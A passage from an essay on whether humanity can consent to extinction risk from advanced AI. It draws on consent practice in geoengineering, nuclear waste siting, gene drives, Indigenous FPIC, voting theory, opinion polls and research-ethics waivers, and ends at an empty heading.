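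The flight itself was about as dangerous as any other large balloon flight. The Saami Council objected to where the research might lead, a concern some philosophers share. Wong cites the argument that research creates "institutional momentum" towards deployment because it builds careers, budgets and expectations. If so, objecting only at deployment is too late. Critics of the cancellation can reply that the experiment might have shown that the technology doesn't work, which would have been useful to everyone, including the Saami.

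The council's objection succeeded partly because Harvard had set up a committee to hear objections. A less scrupulous group can launch without consulting anyone. *How Solar Geoengineering is Clouding Issues of Tribal Consent* (Beaumont, 2024) describes two balloons that flew from Reno, Nevada, to Northern California in February 2023 and released a small amount of sulphur dioxide, a cooling gas, on the way. Beaumont criticises this "move fast, break things" approach for ignoring tribal authority. A consent rule that restrains only those who choose to ask for consent would similarly penalise the most conscientious AI developers.

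### Towns that agreed to store nuclear waste

In the 1990s Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, looked for municipalities willing to let it study their bedrock as a possible site for a nuclear waste store. Voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further studies in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. It eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, where many residents already worked at a nuclear power station. Swedish law gives a municipality a veto over such a store, although the government can override it in exceptional cases. Östhammar's council voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved the store in 2022.

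Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization also asked for volunteers, and 22 communities came forward from 2010. By 2024 it was considering a site in northwestern Ontario near the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. In an Ignace poll that spring, 77% of voters favoured hosting the waste, and the council agreed in July. The Nation's members voted in November to let the project move to the next stage, and the organisation selected the site ten days later. The Nation emphasised that it had not approved the waste store itself and would first carry out its own assessment. FPIC is meant to involve a separate decision at each phase, as happened here.

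The Canadian process has critics. Ignace has about 1,200 residents and stands to receive roughly C$170 million over 80 years, or nearly C$1,800 per resident per year. A struggling town may find that hard to refuse, though a fair payment for bearing a risk is not necessarily a bribe. A more serious objection is that others who might face a risk had no vote, including people along the transport routes and the nearby Eagle Lake First Nation, which went to court in December 2024, arguing that the site also lay in its traditional territory.

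Ontario Power Generation promised not to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste beside Lake Huron without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. In January 2020 the Nation's members rejected the plan by 1,058 votes to 170, and the company abandoned it.

These votes worked reasonably well because the voters would bear most of the risk and the waste could go elsewhere. Storuman's refusal protected Storuman but left Östhammar free to accept the waste.

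### Mosquitoes that cross borders

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists at Target Malaria, a research consortium, hope to use one to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. They began with mosquitoes that had no gene drive, releasing several thousand genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso in July 2019.

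The team asked individuals for written consent when it needed something from them personally, such as permission to collect mosquitoes in their homes. It could not do this for the release, because the mosquitoes could fly into any home, including those of people who had not signed. Instead it spent several years explaining the work and asked the village to agree as a community, through a procedure worked out with the villagers. Campaigners complained that the villagers had not heard enough about the risks or about the eventual aim of releasing a gene drive. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government shut the whole project down, despite the communities' agreement.

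Seeking consent village by village made sense for sterile male mosquitoes, because they leave no offspring and die within weeks. But a gene drive might spread across West Africa. If Bana agreed to a release and a village in Ghana refused, the insects would cross the border anyway, and Bana's agreement could not make that acceptable to the people of Ghana.

### Consent to cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering goes further, because it would deliberately change the climate for everyone and nobody could opt out. The most discussed method is sulphate aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would probably cool the Earth within a year or two, but it could also change rainfall.

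The best-known guidelines are the Oxford Principles, which academics at British universities proposed in 2009. The second principle calls for public participation. Wherever possible, researchers should notify and consult those affected by their work, and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent. The word "ideally" weakens the principle considerably, because researchers could not get consent from everyone affected by a planetary experiment.

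The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* objects that the principles assume all humanity shares a common fate. It describes a hypothetical coalition of developing countries that would start geoengineering if rich countries broke their climate promises and most members approved. If every affected community had to agree, a wealthy country that had caused much of the warming could stop a flooded country from protecting itself.

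Wong argues that the demand for explicit consent depends on a controversial view of politics. Opponents of aerosol injection often call it inherently undemocratic because people could not opt out or directly decide how to use it. Wong thinks this follows only for supporters of participatory democracy, who think a decision is legitimate to the extent that the people subject to it have discussed it and agreed to it. Someone who favours representative democracy might require only hypothetical consent to the institutions that make the decision. Wong also reports Steve Rayner's suggestion that implied consent suits people who trust markets. Choosing a form of consent therefore requires first defending a view of how people should govern themselves.

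He describes two ways to choose a form of consent. The theory-driven approach derives it from a political ideal, while the contextual approach fits it to the particular technology and the political beliefs of the people affected. For example, the philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that early research that could give outsiders control over Indigenous peoples' basic needs must follow those peoples' own laws and decision-making procedures. But a global technology affects people with incompatible beliefs, so the contextual approach cannot give everyone the procedure they consider legitimate.

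Wong is right that critics should not treat explicit consent as the only possible standard, but his argument gives limited support to people who want to proceed without it. Many objections to implied and hypothetical consent do not depend on a belief in participatory democracy. For example, Starr's accident records were a poor guide to what people accept. Supporters of representative democracy would also need a body that represents everyone affected, and no such body exists for the climate or for AI.

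The philosopher Lawford-Smith thinks the world could authorise geoengineering by surveying a large representative sample of its people. She tested this in Australia and found that people there would refuse. She concludes that if other countries agreed, no single actor would be permitted to deploy the technology. One country's answers cannot show what the world thinks, but her proposal at least lets people refuse.

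### Whether polluters may refuse

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering if those refusing are the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. The idea has some appeal, since a man who sets fire to a shared house can hardly forbid his neighbours to flood his bedroom while putting out the fire.

The argument would not justify overriding the Saami Council, since the Saami have contributed very little to global warming. It is also hard to apply to whole countries. The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, but a baby in Ohio has emitted almost none and would live with the effects of the cooling for longer than any oil executive. Even if the American government had lost its right to refuse, countries with low emissions would keep theirs, and aircraft could not cool the Earth without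 also affecting the countries that refused.

An AI developer might use this argument to claim that people who caused climate change have no right to reject an AI system that could solve it. At most, the argument would apply to the largest emitters, so most of the world's poor, such as subsistence farmers in Malawi, could still refuse. If those who create a danger lose the authority to refuse its remedy, then companies racing to build dangerous AI may also have little standing to reject limits on their own work.

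### What FPIC could offer people at risk from AI

The requirement to seek consent early is the easiest to apply to AI. Developers usually publish a system card when a model is ready, after most of the important decisions have been made. Under FPIC, they would have to explain their plans before they designed the model, and then seek agreement separately for training it, using it inside the company and releasing it. People could also propose alternatives, such as a model limited to medical research. A developer could adopt this timetable without settling who should make the final decision.

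Indigenous peoples might claim that their right to free, prior and informed consent already covers catastrophic AI. The UN Expert Mechanism says the right is not limited to projects on their land or to measures that affect them alone, and it lists survival among the interests that can make consent necessary. Government lawyers would answer that the law gives special protection against special burdens, such as the loss of ancestral land, while an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone alike. That answer seems stronger for general laws than for human extinction, which would end every people's right to determine its own future. No court appears to have decided the question.

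Peoples who avoid all contact with outsiders make universal consent even harder. The campaign group Survival International counts nearly 200 of them. The Expert Mechanism says that their isolation can express a lack of consent, and that states must protect their lives and territories without forcing contact on them. Nobody could inform them about AI without violating their clear wish to avoid contact.

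FPIC is harder to apply in full because it was designed for a people with a territory. AI uses land, and FPIC can protect the people who live on it. In January 2025, for example, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected that it had not been consulted about a vast data centre planned for its traditional territory in Alberta. If the Nation stops such a project, it protects its water and avoids the noise. But the developer can train the same model in a data centre elsewhere, so the Nation remains exposed to any catastrophe the model causes unless it can stop the model everywhere.

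Giving every Indigenous people a veto over the model itself would create the same problem as individual vetoes, on a smaller scale. If each of the roughly 5,000 Indigenous peoples had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be less than 1% (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%). Most of humanity would still have no say, because most people are not Indigenous. A resident of Lagos or Chicago belongs to a city and a country, but neither has the shared decision-making customs that FPIC relies on.

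Saramaka law offers a closer parallel than FPIC does. The Saramaka's territory is divided among clans (*lö*) that run their own affairs. According to testimony before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, clans do not interfere with one another unless something affects all the Saramaka. If one clan tried to sell its land, the others could object and stop the sale, because the territory ultimately belongs to the whole people. By the same reasoning, a country could regulate its own chatbots as it liked but would need the agreement of the other countries before it let a company build a system that might kill everyone. The clans can enforce their rule because they recognise a common law and common leaders, which countries mostly do not.

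## Whether voters or governments can consent for everyone

If nobody can ask each person on Earth, perhaps a vote or a decision by a representative body can take the place of individual consent. Countries already make decisions about war, taxation and nuclear power this way, and some writers want them to do the same for the risks of AI.

Häggström calls for elections centred on AI risk and for well-informed voters, but says that at present "we have none of this". Even if developers avoid a catastrophe, he expects them to severely disrupt the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks doing this without the population's clear agreement is unjust.

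The technology ethicist Brian Green makes a looser proposal in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2023). He points out that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but the pedestrian it may hit does not. Since sending every American a form would be impractical, he wants elected officials to look after the public's interests and society as a whole to discuss which uses of AI it will accept. He calls this societal informed consent. He thinks society "certainly does not consent" to doomsday scenarios. That is surely true of doomsday itself, but developers are asking people to accept a chance of it in return for cures and wealth. Some people might agree to that, and a society-wide discussion has no rule for deciding between them and those who refuse.

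### Why a majority may overrule the rest

A citizen usually has to obey a law she voted against, partly because she had the same say as everyone else. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that always gives a result, even if only a tie, and meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule favours neither option.
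- Positive responsiveness: if there is a tie and one voter moves towards an option, that option wins.

These conditions are attractive when a town is choosing between a library and a swimming pool. Neutrality is harder to defend when one option might kill everybody and the other is to wait. Many constitutions reject neutrality for amendments by requiring at least two-thirds of the votes, and under Buchanan and Tullock's model, very harmful decisions should likewise require near-unanimity.

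Outvoted citizens can also hope to win next time. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. But a vote to launch a dangerous AI system may be harder to reverse than a vote to wait for a safer one. Suppose a parliament votes on the launch every year, and supporters have an independent 20% chance of winning each vote. They need to win only once, and their chance of doing so within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Sweden requires parliament to approve the same constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If supporters of the launch had to win two years in a row, their chance of success over the decade would fall to about 27%.

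The third reason to accept majority decisions is that they cannot override certain rights. A town cannot vote to kill a healthy resident and distribute his organs. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, even though parliament had passed it and the passengers would probably have died anyway.

But putting people at risk is different from killing them deliberately, and democracies do impose deadly risks on people who object, most clearly through conscription. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them conscripts, and roughly one in 40 (2.5%) died, which is higher than Scott Aaronson's limit of 2% for AI. But governments justified conscription by the danger of losing the war, and most would have found it hard to justify sending men to die for faster economic growth. Soldiers could also expect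 their families and country to outlive them, whereas human extinction would leave no survivors.

A majority vote for dangerous AI would still have some moral weight, because voting is fairer than letting a few executives decide. But the outvoted minority could demand the kind of justification that governments gave conscripts, namely that not taking the risk would be worse.

### Who should have a vote

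Before a vote, someone has to decide who may take part, and holding another vote to decide that raises the same question. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One popular solution is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, if taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, since nobody can tell who will be affected until they know what the voters will choose. Critics find this absurd because it might give Peruvians a vote on Danish school meals. But it is easy to tell who is affected by a risk of human extinction, because it affects everyone.

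Americans make up about 4% of the people whom American developers put at risk. Around 155 million of them voted in the 2024 presidential election, so a bare majority of those voters would be less than 1% of humanity. Even if Americans approved superintelligence in a flawless referendum, most of the people who might die would have had no vote.

A rival solution, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people who must obey the law. Kenyans don't have to obey American law, so this view gives them no claim to vote on it. But they can still object if that law lets companies endanger them. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. The smelter was legal in Canada, but Canada had no right to let it injure people across the border.

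The boundary problem makes it much harder for a country to justify permitting a global risk than forbidding one. If Congress banned superintelligence, it would restrict only people and companies under American law. Foreigners might lose benefits they had hoped for, but they have a weaker claim to those benefits than to their lives.

A world vote would include everyone, but the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, estimates that about 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. Their governments could sign a treaty, but the signature would be hard to present as the people's own decision.

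There is some public support for international control. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts. More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs to manage the risks of advanced AI. Only about 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts wanted technology companies to manage them. The experts who replied may be unrepresentative, since 8,000 were emailed, and the survey did not include voters outside the US. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, the median share of people who trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively was 37%, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Most people outside the US would therefore probably not choose the US government to decide for them.

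### What people tell pollsters

Nobody has held such a vote, but pollsters have asked many people about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked about regulation two years running. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and that is a reason to read its questions carefully. The table adds a British poll that YouGov conducted for ControlAI, another campaign group, and another finding from Pew's survey.

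| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | US adults, October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | High 33% |
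| Quinnipiac University | US adults, March 2026 | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not?" | Yes 13%, no 74% (15% and 69% in April 2025) |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and if so, when? | Never 30%, only once it is shown to be safe and controllable 34% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Should the law ban AI smarter than humans? | Yes 60% |
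| Pew Research Center | Adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | Median: more concerned 34%, equally both 42%, more excited 16% |

Americans clearly want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, but it is less clear that they want it to stop. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, predicts that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. They are more hostile to superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building it.

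The public is cautious about AI mainly for reasons other than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov (2026) found in May and June that most Americans do not consider AI an existential threat. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking about her job, so her answer does not show what risk of extinction she would accept.

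Campaigners sometimes overstate what these polls show. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, explains that the survey found only 5% support for the present state of unregulated development. The other 95% include people who were unsure or would be content with modest regulation. The 64% figure from the same survey is more useful. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks it down into the two answers shown in the table. More than half of the 64% would allow superhuman AI if developers first showed that it was safe.

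Even a perfect poll would not authorise anything, because people who answer a pollster are, in Simmons's terms, reporting an attitude rather than performing an act of consent. They have no reason to think their answers will decide the matter, and they may have spent only a few seconds on it. A survey could authorise something if governments announced beforehand that they would follow its result, which would be close to Lawford-Smith's proposal for geoengineering. Still, the recent polls give little support to a developer who says the public would agree to unregulated development.

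### What American voters decided in November 2026

The American midterms of November 2026 came closer to Häggström's kind of election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress, that anger about data centres helped them in important races, and that the AI industry's political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, and that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good.

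Some politicians read the result as an instruction to restrain the industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who called it the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". They also report that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. A group with ties to Anthropic spent more than $1.6 million to help a Democrat facing a primary challenger. People who build AI have the same right as others to support candidates, but an election whose campaigns they help fund is a poor way for the public to give them permission.

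Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical about what the voters decided. AI came closest to being on the ballot in local measures on data centres, and 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio. Some were bans, while others only changed zoning or approval rules. CBS News polling had linked opposition to data centres with worries about the environment and local resources, and a town that votes to protect its water has not voted on the risk of extinction. Developers can also build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

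Even a campaign with more discussion of AI risk might not have settled the matter, because voters choose between candidates with views on many subjects. For example, an election might involve five equal groups of voters and three issues: AI, taxes and schools. Three of the groups agree with the Fast Party on two issues each, a different pair for each group, and vote for it. The other two groups disagree with it on all three. The Fast Party wins 60% of the vote, although 60% of voters oppose its policy on each issue. This is called Ostrogorski's paradox. A referendum on AI alone would avoid it, as long as the question was clear.

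Häggström's other condition, an informed electorate, matters because a widespread mistake about AI could make a large electorate almost certain to choose wrongly. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that large groups can judge much better than their members. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 2%. His theorem applies to questions of fact, such as whether a safety method works. The better reason to ask people is to decide how much risk they should accept, which the theorem cannot determine.

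### Whether governments have already decided

The most prominent public refusal so far is a statement on superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public support alone therefore could not lift the ban. The statement does not specify how large a majority would count as strong, or whether the public means Americans or everyone.

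The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, about one in every 160,000 people worldwide, and they can refuse only for themselves. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "we did", but the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

Legislators can refuse on behalf of more people. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place, and create a cabinet-level agency. After the midterms, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to stop superintelligence. The bill is only a proposal because Congress has not passed it, but its slow progress does not show that Congress has accepted the risk.

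A defender of the developers can argue that elected governments have already decided to allow the risk. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of them stopped its development. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and a year later he signed a milder law. Governments usually allow new machines by not forbidding them, rather than by voting on each one, and voters who dislike the result can replace their government.

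This view has a respectable legal precedent. In 1978 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a challenge to a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that the choice to use nuclear power was so fundamental that parliament had to make it, and that parliament had done so in its Atomic Energy Act. Citizens then had to bear the small risk that remained after all reasonable precautions. But the judgment also counts against the claim that a government can accept a new and serious danger by doing nothing, since the court required parliament to decide.

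The EU AI Act is the nearest equivalent for AI. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It allows developers to offer the most capable general models in Europe if they assess and reduce the systemic risks. Its preamble mentions the risk of people losing control of a model, so legislators knew about this risk and chose conditions instead of a ban. Their vote can reasonably count as authorisation for ordinary AI products in Europe. The vote is much weaker evidence that Europeans accept a serious chance of extinction, because the act sets no acceptable probability and nobody put that question to the parliament. EU residents are also only about 5% of the people at risk.

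The case is weaker still in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Donald Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. But he has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Pulse of NH. Someone who does not believe a risk is real has not agreed to bear it, and he certainly has not agreed on behalf of others. Some company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which suggests that they do not consider the matter settled.

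On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that calls for internal and external reviews. Congress did not vote on it. Trump called it a "constitution", but constitutions usually limit the powerful in the name of the people, and in this accord the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord may make AI safer, which would be worthwhile, but it covers how the companies should handle the risk and does not settle whether they may impose it.

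The United States announced in September that it would hold a dialogue with China on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so the talks could eventually lead to an agreement that greatly reduces the danger. But an agreement to proceed would not amount to everyone's consent, since Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out and four-fifths of the people at risk live outside both countries.

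A government's decision can be unpopular and still legitimate. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but presidents may lawfully make unpopular decisions between elections. The stronger objection is that no government has openly stated the risk of extinction, asked its legislature to accept that risk and won the vote. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel similarly wants democratically legitimate bodies to approve experimental technologies.

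### Assemblies chosen by lot

In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig complains that it never did. Citizens' assemblies are another way to involve the public. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, pay experts on different sides to brief them, and give them time to argue before they make recommendations.

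A few assemblies have considered AI:

- During the 2023 AI summit in Britain, a People's Panel of 11 members of the public followed the debates for several days. They recommended a global body to govern AI and a British system with citizens at the heart of decisions.
- That autumn Stanford researchers ran a forum for Meta with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants mostly accepted humanlike chatbots, as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.
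- In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 residents for three weekends to advise on the EU's approach to AI.

The Meta forum shows how much power agenda-setters have. Its participants could discuss how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Meta should build more powerful AI. Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals also applies to the forum.

An assembly also cannot consent for anyone else, since nobody elected its members. But it can give voters a careful judgement by people like themselves, which elections often lack. Ireland has combined an assembly with a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament then put the question to voters, and about 66% approved the change in May 2018.

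A similar process for AI could begin with a global assembly. If organisers chose 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 42 would be American and 178 Indian. If 640 of them rejected the risk after hearing the evidence, most of humanity would very likely do the same with equal time and information. In 2021, a global assembly of 100 people discussed climate change, so the idea is practical, although some governments might punish members for speaking freely.

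Such a process would take a year or more, and developers would release many new models in the meantime. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, proposes that developers immediately stop training new frontier models and that the halt be made international through negotiation with China, so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". Without some pause, the assembly might be asked to approve a risk that developers had already taken.

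## When research ethics allows exposure without consent

Medical researchers may not start a dangerous study and ask participants for permission afterwards. But ethics committees let some studies go ahead without anyone's consent, and a defender of AI developers could argue that releasing a model deserves similar treatment.

### From Nuremberg to Helsinki

In 1946 and 1947 American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 German doctors and officials for crimes that included freezing, infecting and poisoning concentration camp prisoners in experiments. They convicted 16 and listed ten conditions for any experiment on people, now called *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The judges noted that people who defend human experiments say they produce results "for the good of society" that no other method could. AI developers argue similarly when they point to future cures. The judges accepted that some experiments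 are justified, but made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

Another of their conditions forbids an experiment that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the doctors running it are also subjects. Even then, the doctors need the consent of the other subjects. AI developers who claimed this exception because they too would die in an extinction would therefore still need everyone else's consent.

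American researchers did not always follow the code. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, government doctors withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to watch the disease develop. Congress then created a national commission, whose *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three principles for research. Respect for persons requires consent from those able to give it. Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and increase benefits, and justice requires that harms and benefits be shared fairly. Consent is only one of these requirements, so an ethics committee can reject a study even when volunteers are willing to join.

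The World Medical Association, which represents doctors' organisations, adopted its own research ethics code, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. Its announcement, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024), mentions calls for community engagement among the changes. Researchers must still put participants' rights above the search for knowledge, so talking to a community supplements individual consent rather than replacing it.

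### Five tests for a waiver

A waiver of consent is an ethics committee's ruling that a study may proceed without participants' informed consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a US committee can normally grant one only if the study meets five conditions. For example, a researcher might seek a waiver to search 50,000 old hospital records to find out whether a heartburn drug weakens bones.

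- Minimal risk: the study must be no riskier than daily life or routine examinations. Reading old records cannot break anyone's bones, though a leak could embarrass people.
- Impracticability: she could not practicably do the study without the waiver. Many patients have moved, and those she could trace might not be typical.
- Identifiable data: if she uses records that identify people, she must need them in that form. Here she has to match each patient's prescriptions with later fractures.
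- Rights and welfare: the waiver must not harm the patients' rights or welfare, as it might if insurers could see the results.
- Later information: whenever appropriate, she must tell patients more afterwards. If the drug proves dangerous, those still taking it should hear about it.

Researchers can easily exaggerate how impractical it would be to ask for consent. For studies that hide some facts from volunteers, the Belmont Report tells committees to distinguish disclosure that would ruin the research from disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator.

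Minimal risk also depends on whose daily life sets the standard. A soldier at war faces far more danger than most people, but that should not entitle researchers to endanger him further. The University of Nebraska Medical Center therefore uses the daily life of the average person as the standard in its guidance on *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*.

The committee may excuse researchers from asking for consent if their study passes every test for a waiver. But if someone has already refused a request for broad consent to the storage and reuse of their tissue or identifiable data, the committee may not waive their consent to that use.

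The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees US drug and device trials, adopted a similar waiver in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) and limited it to minimal-risk trials. One federal waiver, for studies of public benefit programmes, has no minimal-risk test. State or local officials must run or approve these studies, which might compare two ways of paying rent support. Those officials already have authority over the programme, but no official has similar authority over a risk to all of humanity.

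### Emergency research and PolyHeme

A man bleeding to death after a car crash cannot consent to a clinical trial, and his family may be hours away. If doctors could never study such patients, they would have to keep using treatments that nobody had properly tested. Since 1996 the FDA has allowed trials without consent in these cases under what *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (FDA, 1996) calls a "narrow exception".

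The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets the conditions for enrolling patients without their consent. The patients' lives must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, the treatment must be too urgent to wait for a representative's consent, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. The trial must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other earlier studies.

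Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, publicise its risks and expected benefits before it starts, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. While there is still time to treat the patient, the team must try to reach the patient's representative or, failing that, a relative who can object. Once patients recover enough, the team must tell them about the trial and let them leave it if they wish.

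Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that under these arrangements the community in essence "consents". That overstates the rule, which requires researchers to consult the community but not to win a vote. When the FDA proposed the rule, the consultation and disclosure requirements drew more comments than any other part. Most commenters supported them, but some thought they were impossible to meet.

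The best-known trial under this exception tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. Between 2003 and 2006, researchers at 29 US trauma centres enrolled 714 badly injured patients. Ambulances did not carry blood, so the standard treatment was salt water. Crews gave salt water to half the patients and PolyHeme to the other half. In hospital, doctors could keep giving PolyHeme to the patients who had started on it for up to 12 hours, while the others received donated blood if they needed it.

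After 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the others. If the difference was real, PolyHeme caused about one extra death for every 26 patients who received it, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The FDA refused to approve the product in 2009, and Northfield went out of business.

The bioethicists Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson had objected in an open letter in 2006, while the trial was still running. They accepted that salt water was an unsatisfactory treatment in an ambulance. But hospitals had donated blood, which works, so in their view the exception no longer applied once a patient arrived. The researchers replied that they had to continue in hospital to learn whether PolyHeme could safely replace early transfusions, which carry their own risks.

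The Wall Street Journal also reported that year that, in an earlier trial on surgical patients, 10 of the 81 who received PolyHeme had heart attacks within a week and two of them died, while none of the 71 in the comparison group had one. Northfield blamed the way doctors had managed patients' fluids. It had not published the results, so communities near the trauma centres could not consider them when researchers asked for their views. Residents could opt out only if they had heard of the trial and remembered to wear a special bracelet.

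### Trials on whole villages and hospitals

In a cluster trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups to a treatment and compare the groups. They do this when they cannot treat people separately, as with a radio campaign about hand-washing that reaches everyone in range.

In 2017, researchers in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta began releasing mosquitoes in 12 of the 24 clusters into which they had divided an area with about 312,000 inhabitants. The mosquitoes carried Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue fever. As in the Burkinabe village of Bana, nobody could keep the insects out of an unwilling resident's garden. The team sought community leaders' support for the release and asked individuals for consent before taking their blood. Dengue cases fell by 77% in the treated clusters.

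The trial succeeded, but the leaders' support did not amount to the residents' consent. The Ottawa Statement, guidelines for cluster trials published by Charles Weijer and colleagues in 2012, allows a mayor or hospital director to let researchers enrol a group, but not to consent on its members' behalf. If researchers cannot ask the members, an ethics committee may waive their consent only if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. The limit on risk is therefore stricter for people who have no way to refuse.

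A global AI risk resembles a cluster trial in which all of humanity is one cluster. Under the Ottawa rules, a developer who could not let people opt out would have to keep the risk minimal, no matter how many governments approved.

### Facebook's posts and Zurich's bots

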